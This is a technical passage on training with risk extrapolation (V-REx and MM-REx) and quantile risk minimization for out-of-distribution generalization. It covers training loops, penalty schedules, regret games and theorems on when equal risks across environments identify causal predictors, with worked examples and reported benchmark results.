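Training with negative weights needs only a small change to ordinary training code. MM-REx and V-REx both depend on the data only through the m training risks, so each step computes the average loss in each environment and combines these losses.

### The training loop

1. Draw a minibatch from every environment and compute the model's average loss on each. These averages estimate R₁, …, R_m.
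2. Combine them into a single number, the V-REx or MM-REx objective.
3. Change the parameters by a gradient step on that number, and return to step 1.

For V-REx, the gradient in step 3 is

Σ_e [1 + (2β/m)(R_e − R̄)] ∇R_e,

where R̄ is the average training risk. The weight on each environment's gradient depends on how far its risk is from the average. MM-REx gives the worst environment's gradient a weight of 1 + (m − 1)α and every other gradient a weight of −α. A negative weight pushes that environment's risk up. The table lists the weights for predictors A and B from the earlier three-environment example.

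| Objective | Weights for A (risks 0.10, 0.20, 0.40) | Weights for B (risks 0.44, 0.45, 0.45) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V-REx, β = 10 | 0.11, 0.78, 2.11 | 0.96, 1.02, 1.02 |
| V-REx, β = 100 | −7.89, −1.22, 12.11 | 0.56, 1.22, 1.22 |
| MM-REx, α = 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, 2 | −0.5, 2, −0.5 or −0.5, −0.5, 2 |

The V-REx weights add up to three rather than one, which only affects the step size.

B's second and third risks are equal, so either environment could count as the worst. A tiny change in the parameters, or a different minibatch, can move a weight from −0.5 to 2. In general, the weight jumps by 1 + mα. The V-REx weights change gradually and all approach 1 as the risks become equal, so near equality V-REx lowers all the risks together, much as ERM does. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* plots the two gradients for two environments and shows this difference. On Colored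 MNIST, V-REx had a test accuracy of 68.7% and MM-REx 66.1%, and MM-REx varied more between runs.

Small minibatches inflate the V-REx penalty. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of one environment and 20% of another, so the true variance of the two risks is 0.0025. With 32 examples from each environment, sampling noise adds about 0.0020 to the measured variance on average, so almost half of the penalty comes from noise. Doubling the batch size halves this added variance.

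### When to raise the penalty

A network that predicts the same thing for every input often has similar risks in all training environments. A strong penalty at the start of training therefore pushes the network towards a constant prediction before it has learned anything useful. But once the network has memorized its training examples, the penalty has little effect, as with group DRO. Krueger and colleagues found that training for long enough on Colored MNIST with ERM alone drives the V-REx penalty almost to zero.

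They therefore start with a weak penalty and raise it in one jump, lowering the learning rate in proportion. On Colored MNIST, the best time to raise it was after about 100 passes through the data. To find this point without test data, they suggest watching for the start of overfitting, when accuracy on the training examples begins to rise above accuracy on held-out examples from the same environments. They derived this rule from their Colored MNIST runs and say it still needs testing on another task.

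Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, measured the effect of the warm-up by comparing training from random parameters with training that began with 400 steps of ERM. On Colored MNIST, the ERM start raised the accuracy of V-REx from 55.2% to 71.6% and that of IRM from 52.5% to 69.7%. Group DRO stayed below 30% either way. A network trained on grey digits, so that it couldn't use colour, reached 72.1%. They tuned every method on data from the test environment, so all these accuracies are optimistic, but runs with and without the warm-up both had this advantage.

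### Choosing α or β from the expected shift

Suppose a developer expects new environments up to k times as far from the centre of the hull as a training environment, and in the same direction. Since the extrapolated set is 1 + mα times as wide as the hull, it reaches that far if

α = (k − 1)/m.

In the example of two countries with 80% and 90% of cows on grass, the centre is 85% and each country is 5 points from it. A country with 60% of cows on grass is 25 points from the centre, so k = 5 and α = 2.

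No such formula gives β in advance, but the developer can work out the matching α after training. Once V-REx has converged, the weighted gradients above sum to zero. The predictor is then a stationary point of the risk on the combination with weights 1/m + (2β/m²)(R_e − R̄). The most negative of these weights gives an effective extrapolation strength of

α_eff = (2β/m²)(R̄ − min_e R_e) − 1/m.

If V-REx converged to A's risks with β = 100, α_eff would be 2.63. With β = 10, α_eff would be slightly below zero, so the combination would still be an ordinary mixture rather than an extrapolation.

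This check is useful because suitable values of β differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Krueger and colleagues settled on 0.1 for one set of photographs and 1 for simulated robot control, but searched between 100 and 1,000,000 on Colored MNIST. They also tested variants of Colored MNIST with an added covariate shift, trying 340 random settings at each level of shift. At strong shifts, V-REx beat chance in only 2% to 24% of those settings, depending on the variant.

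### Choosing from a held-out environment

To choose α without guessing the size of the shift, a developer can leave out each training environment in turn, train on the rest with several values of α, and keep the value that does best on the environments left out. The extreme environments are the informative ones. If misleading backgrounds make up 10%, 20% and 40% of three environments, the 20% environment lies between the other two and gives no reason to extrapolate. Extrapolating from the other two to the 40% environment requires α = 2. When the developer trains on all three, it makes more sense to keep the enlargement factor (here 5) than to keep α, because the same α enlarges the set more when there are more environments.

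Held-out examples from the training environments can't replace a held-out environment for model selection. On Colored MNIST, relying on colour gives 85% accuracy on such examples and relying on shape gives 75%, so selecting on them favours the wrong model. When Krueger and colleagues selected models this way, V-REx did no better than ERM on Colored MNIST. For robot control, they tuned β and the warm-up on one task and used the same values on two others. This is a reasonable fallback if a similar problem with known test results exists.

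### Choosing a probability: quantile risk minimization

Eastwood and colleagues replace the worst case with a probability. They assume that nature draws environments at random from some distribution, in the way that a developer might draw hospitals from a national list. The risk of a fixed predictor f in the next environment is then a random number. Quantile risk minimization picks the f with the lowest p-quantile of risk, which is the smallest t such that

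P(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ p.

With p = 0.9, the predictor's risk stays at or below t in 90% of environments. Setting p = 1 gives the worst case over all environments that can occur, and p = 0.5 gives the median. Eastwood and colleagues write this probability as α, but it is not the extrapolation strength.

The developer has only m observed risks from which to estimate the distribution. If the estimate gave no probability to anything above the largest training risk, a p close to 1 would lead back to group DRO. The practical algorithm, empirical quantile risk minimization (EQRM), avoids this by smoothing. It replaces each observed risk with a small normal distribution around it, so that the probability of a risk below t is

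F(t) = (1/m) Σ_e Φ((t − R_e)/h),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A common choice for the width is h = (4/(3m))^0.2 · s, where s is the standard deviation of the training risks, computed with m − 1 in the denominator. The smoothed distribution has a tail beyond the largest training risk, and the tail is longer when the risks are more spread out. Each training step computes the m risks, finds the t at which F(t) = p by repeatedly halving an interval, and takes a gradient step on t.

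A simpler version fits one normal distribution to all the risks. Its objective is

R̄ + z_p s,

where z_p is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The table gives this objective for A and B.

| p | z_p | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.447 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.429 | 0.454 |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 0.485 | 0.456 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.589 | 0.460 |

B becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 93%. With the kernel version, A's 95% quantile is higher, at 0.54, although A's largest training risk is only 0.40.

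By the result of Xie and colleagues, this objective is also a worst case over a ball of weights. For two environments it matches MM-REx with

α = z_p/√2 − 1/2.

On this scale, p = 76% corresponds to group DRO, p = 95% gives α ≈ 0.66 and p = 99% gives α ≈ 1.14. Eastwood and colleagues also relate p to β. For a fixed predictor, the normal version equals the V-REx objective divided by m when β = m z_p/s, provided both use the same variance estimate. A fixed p therefore corresponds to a β that grows as the risks become more equal.

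The probability p is meaningful only if the training environments and the next one come from the same distribution. Eastwood and colleagues suggest drawing 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data and using the model in all American hospitals. If the next hospital is in another country, p is no longer the chance of success. Colored MNIST doesn't meet the assumption either, since its test environment reverses the link between colour and label. In that experiment they searched values of p between 1 − e^−100 and 1 − e^−1000, which correspond to α between about 9.5 and 31 under the normal version. No one could estimate such probabilities from two environments, so p only sets the strength of a penalty here.

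Even when the assumption holds, p is accurate only with many environments. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of examples in each both grow. By their formula, estimating p to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take more than 30,000 environments. The constants in such bounds are usually very loose, but a handful of environments is clearly too few.

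### When EQRM recovers the causal predictor

The recovery theorem has two parts, and the first covers the limit as p approaches 1. Suppose some predictor f₀ has the same risk r₀ in every training environment. In the normal version, the chosen predictor must satisfy R̄ + z_p s ≤ r₀, since otherwise f₀ would be better. If the loss is never negative, this gives s ≤ r₀/z_p. As p approaches 1, z_p grows without limit, so the spread s shrinks to zero while the average risk stays at or below r₀. The limit is therefore the predictor with the lowest risk among those with equal risks across the training environments. The kernel version has the same property if h can approach zero only when s does. The width given above meets this condition, but the popular Silverman's rule of thumb doesn't.

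The second part states when that limit is the causal predictor. Eastwood and colleagues assume that Y = β*ᵀX + N, that the predictors are linear with squared error, and that the causal coefficients β* have the same risk in every environment. For a predictor with coefficients β* − x, the risk above that of the causal predictor is

xᵀE_e[XXᵀ]x + 2xᵀE_e[NX].

The limit is the causal predictor if x = 0 is the only x for which this excess is equal in all environments and no greater than zero. This condition nearly restates the conclusion, but it is easy to check in some cases. For example, it holds if, for each input, some environment differs from a common baseline only by a shift in that input or a change in its noise variance.

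An experiment tested this in the three-variable model, with v₁ fixed at 1, v_Y fixed at 2, and v₂ varying at random over 1,000 environments. As p approached 1, the coefficients approached those of the causal predictor. For each quantile of the test risk, the predictor trained for that quantile did best.

### EQRM on camera traps and molecules

Eastwood and colleagues also trained on pictures from 243 camera traps, covering 182 species, and tested on 48 other traps. The table lists the mean and quantiles of the risk over the test traps.

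| Method | Mean | 50% | 90% | 99% | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, p = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, p = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, p = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

In the upper tail, each value of p gave the lowest risk at its own quantile, but the median risk was lowest with p = 0.90, not p = 0.50. EQRM also had a lower mean risk than ERM, although it isn't designed to minimize the mean. The test traps may have been harder than the training traps. The EQRM models also continued from a trained ERM model, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

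On a molecule dataset with 44,930 training environments, EQRM with p = 0.99 lowered the worst test risk from 16.04 to 7.16, while the mean risk rose from 0.051 to 0.053. EQRM thus seems most useful with dozens of environments or more, where the upper quantiles of risk are measurable and important.

### How negative weights make a convex problem non-convex

A mixture of convex risks is convex, but subtracting a convex risk can leave a function with more than one minimum. Consider a predictor bX in two environments with risks

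R₁(b) = b² and R₂(b) = 3(b − 1)².

An extrapolated combination of convex risks can be non-convex. Suppose X has mean zero, with variance 1 and Y = 0 in the first environment, and variance 3 and Y = X in the second. For squared loss and the predictor wX, the second derivative of (1 + α)R₁ − αR₂ with respect to w is 2 − 4α, so the combination is concave once α exceeds 1/2. It then also gives X a negative variance, so it is a signed measure and not a probability distribution. Under a probability distribution, a convex loss always has a convex risk.

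The two risks are equal at b ≈ 0.63 (both 0.40) and at b ≈ 2.37 (both 5.60). With α = 2, the MM-REx objective has a local minimum at each point. Gradient descent from any b above 2 stops at the second, where both risks are 14 times as high. Group DRO has only the first minimum. V-REx with β = 100 also has a second minimum, near b = 2.34.

For linear regression, a combination stays convex if Σ_e w_e E_e[XXᵀ] has no negative eigenvalue. If the inputs have the same second moments in every environment, MM-REx is convex at every α. Krueger and colleagues note that the convergence theorem for group DRO would carry over to such convex cases. For linear causal models, Wang and colleagues prove convergence even though the objective is non-convex, under conditions on how the environments differ. For deep networks, the risks are non-convex even before extrapolation, so the practical advice is to train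 from several starting points and reject solutions whose risks are equal but high.

### A repeated game

Rosenfeld and colleagues ask how hard the two ambiguity sets are for a learner who keeps meeting new environments and can retrain after each one. Their game has T rounds. In round t, the learner chooses parameters θ_t. An adversary then chooses weights w_t from the permitted set, and the learner's loss is

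f_t(θ_t) = Σ_e w_{t,e} R_e(θ_t).

The learner knows the training risks R_e, which are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The aim is to keep the regret low:

Regret = Σ_t f_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ_t f_t(θ).

The second term is the total loss of the best single predictor, chosen with knowledge of all T rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss approaches that of this predictor or falls below it.

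For mixtures, no strategy can guarantee regret below

(g²σ_min/16σ_max²) log T.

Here σ_min and σ_max bound the curvature of the risks, and g is the gradient size that the adversary can force for any θ the learner chooses. g is larger when the environments' best parameters differ more. The bound does not depend on the number of environments. ERM on all the rounds so far also has regret of order log T, so no method has a better rate than ERM.

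For example, if the environments have risks (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², the lower bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.86, and ERM's regret is at most about 30, or 0.03 per round.

For the extrapolated set, the result depends on whether the adversary can choose w_t after seeing θ_t. Rosenfeld and colleagues first allow this, and prove that no algorithm can then guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. With α = 1, they use the risks θ² and θ⁴ + θ²/2. If the learner plays |θ| < 1, the adversary chooses twice the first risk minus the second, which is 1.5θ² − θ⁴. This is never negative for |θ| < 1 but equals −10 at θ = 2. If the learner plays |θ| ≥ 1, the adversary chooses θ², so the learner loses at least 1. If the second case fills at least half of the rounds, always playing θ = 0 would have given zero loss. Otherwise, always playing θ = 2 would have given a large negative total loss. The regret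 is at least T/2 either way.

They then consider an oblivious adversary, which fixes its whole sequence in advance. Regret of order √T is now possible, but guaranteeing any regret that grows more slowly than T is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two of them connected. Approximating its size is NP-hard, even to within a factor of two. If A is the graph's table of connections, with 1 for each connected pair and 0 elsewhere, the size of the largest such set is 1 divided by the minimum of

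θᵀ(I + A)θ

over all θ with non-negative entries that sum to one. For three points in a row, the minimum is 1/2, at (1/2, 0, 1/2), and the largest set consists of the two end points. This function is generally non-convex, but Rosenfeld and colleagues write it as (1 + α)R₁ − αR₂ with two strongly convex risks. The adversary plays it in every round, and a learner with slowly growing regret would have to find its approximate minimum.

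Even with unlimited computing power, regret against the oblivious adversary is at least of order √T. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this through the problem of combining experts' forecasts, but a smaller example also works. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, and take three environments with risks

(θ² + θ)/(1 + α), (θ² − θ)/(1 + α) and θ²/α.

Putting weight 1 + α on one of the first two environments and −α on the third gives a loss of θ or −θ. If the adversary chooses between these losses by coin toss each round, the learner's expected loss is zero whatever it does, while the best fixed θ in hindsight has an expected total loss of about −0.8√T over T rounds. A noisy version of ERM, which adds a random linear term to the summed risks before minimizing, achieves regret of order √T if it can solve the non-convex problem in each round.

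### What the game implies for training once

ERM's logarithmic regret only bounds its total loss relative to one fixed predictor, so an ERM model can still do very badly in individual rounds, including the next environment. In a game that represents ordinary training, the adversary plays each training environment once and then one more round. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that ERM's regret grows by an amount of order 1/t in round t, which is a weak guarantee when t is as small as three.

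Despite this result, group DRO can still do better than ERM in a one-off worst case. In the example with risks (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², suppose that 90% of the training data come from the first environment. ERM on the pooled data gives θ = 0.8 and a risk of 3.24 in the second environment, while group DRO gives θ = 0 and a risk of 1 in both. But if all later rounds come from the first environment, a learner who stays at θ = 0 adds 1 to the regret in every round, while ERM moves towards θ = 1. A developer who will retrain as new environments arrive therefore has good reason to use ERM, but worst-case risk is more relevant for a model that won't be retrained.

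The impossibility result for the extrapolated set depends on signed measures. No real distribution can produce a squared error of −10. If the loss is strongly convex on every example, its risk under any real distribution is also strongly convex. ERM would therefore have logarithmic regret again if the adversary could choose only the real distributions in the extrapolated set and gradients stayed bounded. The result shows that signed measures make the game hard, but it doesn't settle whether real distributions outside the hull also make it hard.

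The computational result carries over to training in one case. Adding a large enough constant to R₁ in the graph problem, as extra label noise would, makes R₁ the larger risk everywhere. MM-REx then has to minimize θᵀ(I + A)θ plus a constant, so finding its exact minimum is NP-hard in general. This is a worst-case result and has little bearing on typical risks. Developers routinely train neural networks, although that is also NP-hard in the worst case.

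### Extrapolating the IRM penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, apply extrapolation to the IRMv1 penalty rather than the risk. This penalty is the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to the output scale w. They prove that if the training risks sum to at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes with w. A large network that fits its training data well therefore has a small penalty even if it relies on misleading features.

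The squared gradient of an average is not linear in the distribution, so weighted combinations of IRMv1 penalties do not correspond to penalties on combined distributions. Yoshida and Slavakis solve this by squaring the gradient for each example before averaging:

J_e = E_e[(∂ℓ(w f(X), Y)/∂w)²] at w = 1.

J_e is linear in the distribution and never smaller than the original penalty. Two methods treat J_e as REx treats the risk: mm-IRMv1 penalizes the worst case of J_e over the extrapolated set, and v-IRMv1 penalizes the sum of the J_e plus a multiple of their variance.

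The change can penalise the causal predictor. With squared error, J_e is 4E_e[f(X)²(f(X) − Y)²]. For the causal predictor in the three-variable model, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in every environment, but J_e is 4v₁v_Y, which is positive and differs between environments whenever v₁ does. J_e is zero for the predictor that always outputs zero, so a very strong penalty favours that predictor over the causal one.

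Yoshida and Slavakis tested the methods on linear data with five causes and five effects of Y. The standard deviation of the causes and of the noise in the effects was 0.2 in one training environment and 2, 1 or 0.6 in the other. The table lists the mean squared error of the estimated coefficients, first for the causes, whose true coefficients are 1, and then for the effects, whose causal coefficients are 0.

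| Method | 0.2 and 2 | 0.2 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRMv1 | 0.49, 0.21 | 0.80, 0.46 | 1.42, 0.69 |
| v-IRMv1 | 0.41, 0.22 | 0.50, 0.36 | 1.15, 0.58 |
| mm-IRMv1 | 0.22, 0.13 | 0.22, 0.21 | 1.01, 0.56 |

mm-IRMv1 had the lowest error throughout, and the improvement was clearest for the middle pair of environments. For the widest pair, the standard deviations over three runs were larger than the means. For the most similar pair, all three methods did worse than setting every coefficient to zero, which would give errors of 1 and 0. Extrapolation helped when the environments differed moderately but couldn't make up for environments that barely differed.

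On image data, the smoother version, v-IRMv1, did better on average. With a network of 11.7 million parameters on Colored MNIST, accuracy was 64.7% for IRMv1, 66.8% for mm-IRMv1 and 68.1% for v-IRMv1. With 0.3 million parameters, mm-IRMv1 was slightly ahead of v-IRMv1, at 67.0% to 65.9%. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the reversal to abrupt changes in which environment has the largest penalty, the same weakness that makes MM-REx harder to train than V-REx. Averaged over four image datasets, v-IRMv1 raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3%, while mm-IRMv1 lowered it to 68.0%. On PACS, which contains photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, ERM reached 76.7%, and no version of IRM did better, with or without extrapolation.

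## Checking whether equal risks identify the causal predictor

As α or β grows, MM-REx and V-REx approach the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose training risks are equal. Several theorems give conditions under which this is the causal predictor. They all assume that interventions do not change the equation for Y and that the noise in Y is equally strong in every environment. They differ in which interventions the training data must contain. A developer can compare these requirements with how the data arose.

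### Three settings of every input

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves a theorem for linear structural causal models with squared error. If the training environments include, for each input, three do-interventions that set it to three different values, then any linear predictor with equal risk in all these environments has the causal coefficients.

To see why, suppose that some coefficients are wrong, and let d_i be the causal coefficient of X_i minus the predictor's. Among the inputs with wrong coefficients, pick one, X_j, that influences none of the others. Under do(X_j = x), the error is d_j x + Z, where Z contains the noise in Y and the contributions of the other wrong coefficients. Changing x leaves the distribution of Z alone, because X_j influences nothing in it. The risk is therefore

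d_j²x² + 2d_j E[Z]x + E[Z²].

This is a quadratic in x with a positive leading coefficient, so it takes any given value at most twice. Three different settings of X_j therefore can't all have the same risk, which contradicts the assumption that the risks are equal.

The three-variable model shows why two settings may be too few. Under do(X₂ = c), the risk depends on c only through b²c², so every predictor has the same risk at c = −1 as at c = 1. With a third environment at c = 2, the risks are equal only if b is zero.

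The theorem assumes that the inputs include all causes of Y, but the quadratic argument would also work if hidden variables influenced both X and Y, because Z would still not depend on x. The number of environments is a harder requirement to meet. For ten inputs, the theorem requires 30 environments, each with full control over one input. A gene knockout, which sets a gene's activity to roughly zero, provides only one of the three settings required for that gene.

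### All interventions on the inputs

A second theorem by Krueger and colleagues does not assume linearity. Let f_Y(x) be the distribution that the equation for Y produces at input x. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule such as cross-entropy, meaning that only the true distribution has the lowest expected loss. The best achievable loss must also be the same at every input. If the training environments include every possible intervention on X, then f_Y has strictly lower risk than every other predictor whose risks are equal across those environments.

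Since every input is equally hard, f_Y has the same risk r in all environments. Any other predictor g differs from f_Y at some input x. In the environment do(X = x), which contains only that input, g has risk above r. So if g has the same risk in all environments, that risk is above r.

This result requires a separate environment for every possible input, which no dataset could provide, and Krueger and colleagues say they mean it only to give insight. A developer who had such data could also read f_Y(x) directly from the outcomes under do(X = x).

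The theorem also gives no reason to prefer negative weights. The proof shows that every other predictor has a worst-case risk above r, so group DRO on the same environments would also choose f_Y, though ERM might not. Krueger and colleagues point out that ERM would still use colour if nearly all the data came from the two training environments of Colored MNIST.

### Noise added to the inputs

Wang and colleagues analyse MM-REx, under the name NegDRO, for additive interventions. Their model is linear:

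Y = β*ᵀX + η_Y

X = BX + kY + η_X + δ_e

Here β* holds the causal coefficients, B the effects of the inputs on one another, and k the direct effects of Y on the inputs. No chain of effects may lead from a variable back to itself. The noise terms η_Y and η_X have the same joint distribution in every environment. Environments differ only through δ_e, which may shift the inputs, make them noisier, or both, but must be uncorrelated with η_Y and η_X.

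The model permits hidden confounding, meaning that a hidden variable may influence both X and Y and so make η_X and η_Y correlated. Take one input and a hidden variable H:

X = H + N_X

Y = X + 2H + N_Y

Let H and N_Y have variance 1, and let N_X have variance v = 1 in one environment and v = 4 in the other. The causal coefficient is 1. Regression of Y on X gives 2 in the first environment and 1.4 in the second, because X also carries information about H. The predictor bX has risk

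(3 − b)² + (1 − b)²v + 1,

which is equal in the two environments only at b = 1. Equal risk therefore finds the causal coefficient here, although ordinary regression on the one true cause does not.

### When one set of interventions dominates another

For several inputs, let Δ_e = E[δ_eδ_eᵀ] be the matrix of second moments of the intervention in environment e. Let u_j be the change in the error Y − bᵀX when the intervention adds one unit to the equation for X_j. In the three-variable model, for instance, u = (1 − a − b, −b). Only the causal predictor has u = 0, since every other predictor's error responds to some intervention. The risk is then

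R_e(b) = r(u) + uᵀΔ_e u,

where r(u) is the risk without interventions and is the same in every environment.

The condition of Wang and colleagues is that some weighted average of the intervention matrices strictly dominates a weighted average over other environments:

Σ_e w_eΔ_e ≻ Σ_f w′_fΔ_f.

Both sets of weights are non-negative and sum to one, and A ≻ B means xᵀAx > xᵀBx for every nonzero vector x. If all risks are equal, uᵀΔ_e u is the same in every environment, so both weighted averages give the same value at u. Strict domination allows this only at u = 0. The causal predictor is therefore the only one with equal risks. This argument holds whenever such weights exist, even if the developer doesn't know them.

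This explains how two environments can be enough for any number of inputs. Equal risk in two environments is a single equation, and one equation in a hundred unknowns usually has infinitely many solutions. But suppose that the second environment adds independent noise of variance 1 to every input. The difference between the risks is then

R₂ − R₁ = u₁² + u₂² + … + u_p²,

where p is the number of inputs. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. A single environment with noise in all the inputs therefore does the work of many environments with one intervention each.

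Shifts in the means are less efficient. If δ_e is a fixed shift μ_e, then Δ_e = μ_eμ_eᵀ, which has no effect in any direction perpendicular to μ_e. If each environment shifts the means without adding noise, the developer needs at least p shifted environments, with shifts in p different directions, and normally an unshifted one as well.

The developer can check domination without labels or a causal graph. In this model, differences between the second-moment matrices E_e[XXᵀ] are the differences between the Δ_e in other coordinates. One weighted average of the Δ_e strictly dominates another exactly when the same weighted averages of E_e[XXᵀ] do. In the three-variable model with v = 1 and v = 4, the difference between the input matrices is

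E₂[XXᵀ] − E₁[XXᵀ] = [[3, 3], [3, 6]].

Its eigenvalues, about 1.15 and 7.85, are both positive, so the condition holds. This check does not show that the model is correct, and domination would prove nothing if the environments also changed how Y is generated.

### Three interventions that leave the answer open

Suppose that each of three environments adds noise to a different input:

Δ₁ = diag(1, 0, 0), Δ₂ = diag(0, 1, 0), Δ₃ = diag(0, 0, 1).

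Every input varies, but the diagonal entries of each of the three matrices sum to one. The same is true of every weighted average of them, so none can dominate another by being larger in every position. The risks are equal exactly when u₁² = u₂² = u₃², so the equal-risk predictors form four lines that cross at the causal predictor.

Wang and colleagues use this case to show that equal risk can fail to identify β*. A concrete version shows which predictor training would choose. Add to the three-variable model a third input X₃ that has nothing to do with Y, and set all noise variances to 1 before the interventions. The causal coefficients are (1, 0, 0), with risk 1. The predictor

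X₁ + 0.2X₂ + 0.2X₃

has risk 0.8 in all three environments, and no equal-risk predictor does better. With a large α, MM-REx would choose this predictor or one of three others with the same risk. All four give weight to an input that neither causes Y nor responds to it.

Adding an environment with no intervention solves the problem, because its risk equals the others only if u₁² = u₂² = u₃² = 0. The condition now holds because the average of the three interventions strictly dominates no intervention. A developer planning single-input experiments should therefore also collect unperturbed data.

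Another remedy is to vary the strengths. Wang and colleagues give the example of diag(3, 3, 0), diag(0, 0, 3) and diag(1, 1, 1). None of these environments dominates another, but the average of the first two is diag(1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which dominates the third.

They also prove that their condition is necessary when each environment intervenes on at most one input. It is not necessary in general. With two inputs, consider the matrices

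Δ₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], Δ₂ = [[2, 0], [0, 0]], Δ₃ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]].

The diagonal entries of each matrix sum to two, which again rules out domination. Equal risk in the first two environments requires u₁² = u₂², and equal risk in the first and third requires u₁u₂ = 0. Only u = 0 satisfies both. The correlated noise in the third environment provides information that the condition doesn't count.

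### How close a finite α comes

At finite α, the training risks need not be exactly equal. Wang and colleagues bound the remaining error with a number λ that measures how strongly the environments differ. For non-negative weights w that sum to one, define

A(w) = Σ_e (w_e − 1/m)Δ_e.

This is the weighted average of the interventions minus their simple average. The domination condition is equivalent to the existence of some w for which the smallest eigenvalue of A(w) is positive. Let λ be that eigenvalue. The MM-REx solution b then satisfies

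‖b − β*‖ ≤ Cσ_Y²/(λ(1 + mα)),

where σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in Y and C is a constant. Once α is large, doubling it roughly halves the bound. Environments that differ twice as much also halve it.

The proof covers more than the global minimum. It applies to every stationary point, so gradient descent can't end at a bad local minimum far from β*. The derivation starts by writing the risk without interventions as

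r(u) = σ_Y² + 2hᵀu + uᵀKu,

where K is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The number h_j is the covariance of the noise in X_j with the noise in Y, plus σ_Y² times the direct effect of Y on X_j. It measures how much a predictor could gain by using X_j to guess the noise in Y.

For fixed weights, the MM-REx objective is a quadratic in u with the same constant and linear terms. At a stationary point its slope in the direction of u is zero, and the objective therefore equals σ_Y² + hᵀu. The objective is also a maximum over all permitted weights, so it is at least as large as its value at any particular choice. The choice (1 + mα)w_e − α, with the w that defines λ, gives

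R_MM(b) ≥ σ_Y² + 2hᵀu + (1 + mα)λ‖u‖².

Combining the two statements yields

‖u‖ ≤ ‖h‖/(λ(1 + mα)).

In the three-variable model with v = 1 and v = 4, λ is 1.5 and ‖h‖ is 1. At α = 10, the bound is 0.032 and the size of u is 1/35, about 0.029. If no input is an effect of Y or shares a hidden cause with it, h is zero and every α gives the causal coefficients.

This result is consistent with the earlier example in which MM-REx had a second local minimum, because the environments in that example don't share an equation for Y. When environments do share one and the domination condition holds, the developer doesn't need to train from several starting points.

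### The algorithm and its demand for data

The MM-REx weights jump when a different environment becomes the worst. To make them change smoothly, Wang and colleagues subtract μ times the sum of the squared mixture weights from the objective of the inner maximization, for a small μ > 0. Each iteration finds the weights that maximize this objective at the current coefficients, then takes a gradient step with those weights. After T iterations, the algorithm returns the coefficients at which the gradient was smallest. A second version omits the smoothing and has the same guarantee.

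With μ proportional to 1/√T, the error in the coefficients is at most of order

1/(1 + mα) + T^(−1/4) + (p/n)^(−1/4)⁻¹,

where the last term is simply (p/n)^(1/4) and n is the number of examples in the smallest environment. The guarantee assumes that the noise has no heavy tails. For fixed p, the error from sampling shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

The rate is slow because the difference between the risks is quadratic in u. In the three-variable model with v = 1 and v = 4, this difference is 3‖u‖². If sampling error makes the estimated difference uncertain by 0.01, a u of size about 0.06 could go unnoticed. With 16 times as much data, the uncertainty falls to 0.0025, but the size of u that could go unnoticed only halves, to about 0.03. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could reach the usual rate of n^(−1/2) in their setting.

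Simulations by Wang and colleagues agree with the theory. In their model, Y has two direct causes, each with coefficient 1, one indirect cause and two effects. Any other inputs are unrelated to Y. Of the four environments, one leaves the five related inputs unchanged, one adds noise of variance 9 to each, one shifts their means by 1 to 3, and one adds a little uniform noise. The unrelated inputs also become noisier from one environment to the next. They used 5, 20 and 50 inputs and averaged the results over 200 runs.

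With 20,000 examples per environment, the distance from the causal coefficients fell roughly in proportion to 1/(1 + 4α), down to a floor of about 0.05. That floor comes from the sample size, so raising α further can't lower it. With α fixed at 20 and n between 500 and 20,000, the distance shrank at about the predicted rate of n^(−1/4).

### When only some inputs vary

Intervening on every input is often too expensive or impossible. In the earlier example where only v₁ varied, MM-REx gave (0.5, 0.5) at every α. Each predictor with a + b = 1 has the same risk in every training environment there, so the penalty on unequal risks is zero along this line. The risk on the line is (1 − b)² + b², which has its minimum of 0.5 at b = 0.5, while the causal predictor (1, 0) has a risk of 1.

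The result is different if the effect varies instead of the cause. Let v₂ be 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, with v₁ = v_Y = 1 in both. Equal risk now requires b = 0 but allows any a. The risk is then (1 − a)² + 1, which is lowest at a = 1. Equal risk alone therefore doesn't identify the causal predictor, but choosing the lowest-risk predictor among those with equal risk across environments does.

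Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It requires the following:

- Y shares no hidden causes with the inputs.
- Interventions on the direct effects of Y are uncorrelated with interventions on the other inputs.
- For some weights w, A(w) has no negative eigenvalue, and its block for the direct effects of Y has only positive ones.
- No input is an exact combination of the others, which holds if each has noise of its own.

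Without hidden causes, h_j is nonzero only for the direct effects of Y. Under the second and third requirements, equal risk forces u_j to be zero for exactly those inputs, so hᵀu = 0. The risk is then σ_Y² plus a term that is positive unless u = 0, so any departure from the causal coefficients raises it.

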